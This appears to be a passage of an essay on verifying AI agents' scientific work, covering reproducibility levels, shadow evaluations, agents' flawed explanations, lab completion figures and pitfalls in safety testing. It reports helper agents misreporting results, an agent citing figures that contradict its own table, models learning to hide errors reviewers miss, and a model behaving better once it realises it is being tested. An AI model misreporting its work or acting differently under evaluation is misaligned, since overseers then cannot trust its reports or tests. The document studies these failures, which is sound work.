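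| 4. Traceable | A public record from the raw data to the final figures, including every prompt | Yes, though a reader could find the swap in the record |
| 5. Regenerated | A new program, made with a different agent, whose results fall within ranges published in advance | Yes, if the ranges cover only accuracy |
| 6. Attested | Public confirmation from independent researchers that they have regenerated the results too | Yes, for the same reason |

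Level 5 is the first level that requires a second program, and the new agent that writes it may well clip each patient's gradient correctly. But suppose the hospital's program reaches 84% accuracy, the new one reaches 83%, and the published range is 82% to 86%. Both results fall within the range and so count as agreeing, although only one of the programs protects the patients. The hospital could fix this by also publishing a limit on how much one patient's data can change a training step, which the swapped code would exceed.

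Even with perfect code, the hospital also can't reach a high level, because it can't publish its patients' records. Level 3 requires exact regeneration, which needs the random seed, and anyone who has the seed can recalculate the noise and subtract it. A private program that follows the intended method may therefore stay at Level 1, while one that departs from the method but is trained on public images may reach Level 6.

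Barnes intends the scale to measure how well the researchers monitored the AI's part in the work, not whether the results are true. Barnes acknowledges that identical bugs can survive even at Level 6, which is probably worth the effort only for claims such as the discovery of life on another world. The scale is useful for judging that monitoring, but a reader who wants to know whether the code implements the method also needs something like a list of the contract's lines with the test each one passed.

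### Will automated checking keep up?

Agents produce results faster than people can check them, so it matters whether other agents can do the checking, and there are reasons to think they can. Checks are quickly getting cheaper, and the best model tested on the CRED benchmark caught nearly every error, though models have had more trouble finding the real mismatches in SCICOQA. Checking is also often easier than doing the work. Chen and colleagues could let agents run hundreds of experiments partly because they used benchmarks fixed in advance, rather than someone's opinion, to determine whether a method had worked.

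Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain where this may stop working in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as they can on whether the code clips before it averages. On fuzzy tasks experts often can't agree, for example on whether an experiment on eight small datasets justifies giving up on an idea. People's judgment of such questions can be systematically wrong, and a model trained to win their approval will then learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice and keep the ones they miss.

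So automated checking may well keep pace in determining whether code matches a contract, but that leaves open whether the contract describes a good experiment and what to conclude from the experiment.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that agents still lack this kind of judgment. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had web access, six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for graphics processors. It couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

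One question was about how language models take on different personas and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a certain type of model to handle. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The problem lay outside the engineering, which the agents handled well. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script to reproduce every result. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The reviewer David Africa suspected that this experiment's findings came from choices made after the fact. But the researchers went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything; if anything, the agents were quick to abandon attractive claims.

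The logs instead show that the agents dropped good ideas on weak evidence. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early approaches. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left, but it tried no new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

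AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. The agent's own reviewing tool pointed out that failing with six hand-designed measures doesn't prove that no measure would work. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, it never once recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In these two cases, then, better detection of flaws would not have helped much, because the agents didn't act on the flaws they already knew about. (The tool may not have been especially perceptive either. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.)

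Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second case with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Most of the same problems recurred, although this agent did find a real dataset.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models now outperform both of those tested. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed.

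If they are right about judgment, faster agents will help less than one might expect. An essay by members of the same team, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, makes this point with Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. Suppose people spend a fifth of a project on judging and checking, and agents do the other four fifths 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8 / 100 = 0.208 of its original time, so it is less than five times faster.

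### Right result, wrong explanation

Eulig's paper argues for scoring an agent on three things separately before trusting it: whether its result is correct, whether its explanation of the result is correct, and whether it admits limits and changes its mind when the data contradict it. The evidence is 28 attempts at the particle task, 20 by Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 by two Gemini models. In 4 of the Claude attempts and 3 of the Gemini attempts, the agent reached a result that held up on its own data but defended it with unsound physics.

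Three of these agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons, because they measured the share of each event's light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of that event's total duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the share was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, which shows that muons produce the sharper burst.

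The problem was that the window's length depended on when the last photon arrived. An electron event produced about eight times as many detected photons at that distance, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. If the last photon arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 25 nanoseconds and takes in most of the light, but if it arrives after 8 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts only 2. The difference disappeared at 25 metres, where both particles produce few photons. The code did what the agents described, so comparing it with the description would not have revealed the problem.

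An agent that was honest on one point could still be inaccurate on another. Five agents received background information that included a false claim, and all five rejected the claim after looking at their data. One of them then chose a different measure and justified the choice by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7.

Eulig suggests a low-effort check, which is to work out what the agent's explanation predicts in a setting the agent didn't use to support it, and then run the experiment in that setting. For example, the hospital's agent might explain that its private model beats the older method because clipping limits the influence of unusual patients. The advantage should then shrink when those patients are removed from the data. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the accuracy is real.

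This check caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required someone who already knew the right measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the checks would work on new ones. One person classified the cases, which came from a single area of physics and from models that are now old. The study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

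In the same experiment, when the instructions gave the formula for the right measure, all five Opus agents implemented it correctly and pointed out where it became unreliable. This is some reassurance about supervised work. Eulig concludes that such agents are reliable tools but not yet reliable co-authors. Eulig accepts that checking the result alone can be enough for applications where new data will resemble the test data.

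### What completion figures establish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

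These figures measure how often the agent finished the job, as far as OpenAI could tell. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judged success and the company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, where a silent divergence is hardest to rule out. If 15% of the completed two-to-four-hour tasks contained a silent divergence, the agents would have completed 39% faithfully rather than 46%. Nobody has published the real percentage. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

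A failed task isn't evidence of unfaithful code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam allows that some tasks may have been ambiguous or impossible, or that the agent's tools may have been faulty.

Agents produce more work than any researcher can read closely. In October, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. A laboratory could have people read a random sample of all the work, including the failures, and save the closest reading for shared code and for results used to decide what to do next. Agents should also keep a list of the ideas they dropped, with the evidence for dropping each one.

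#### When the research is about safety

In safety research, unlike most research, the welcome result is often that nothing happened, such as a model showing no sign of deceiving its users. Broken code easily produces this result. If a bug sends the model empty prompts, for example, the model will show no deception. The result is wrong, but because it is welcome, researchers have little reason to inspect it.

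Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such errors could mislead a laboratory about a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. In one of their examples, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`. The model under test may see the name, realise it is being tested and behave better than usual. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

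Another concern is evidence that isn't independent. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. Now suppose an agent wrote one scoring script for all three, and there is a 5% chance that the script has a fault that makes every model pass. The chance that all three miss the dangerous model is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. Adding a hundred more tests that use the same script would hardly reduce it.

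In many fields, people discover a wrong conclusion when they try to build on it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a laboratory can't safely rely on this for a model that might cause serious harm, so it has to find the error before releasing the model. The laboratory can check each safety test by running it on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test finds nothing wrong with that model, its clean results for other models are not evidence that they are safe.
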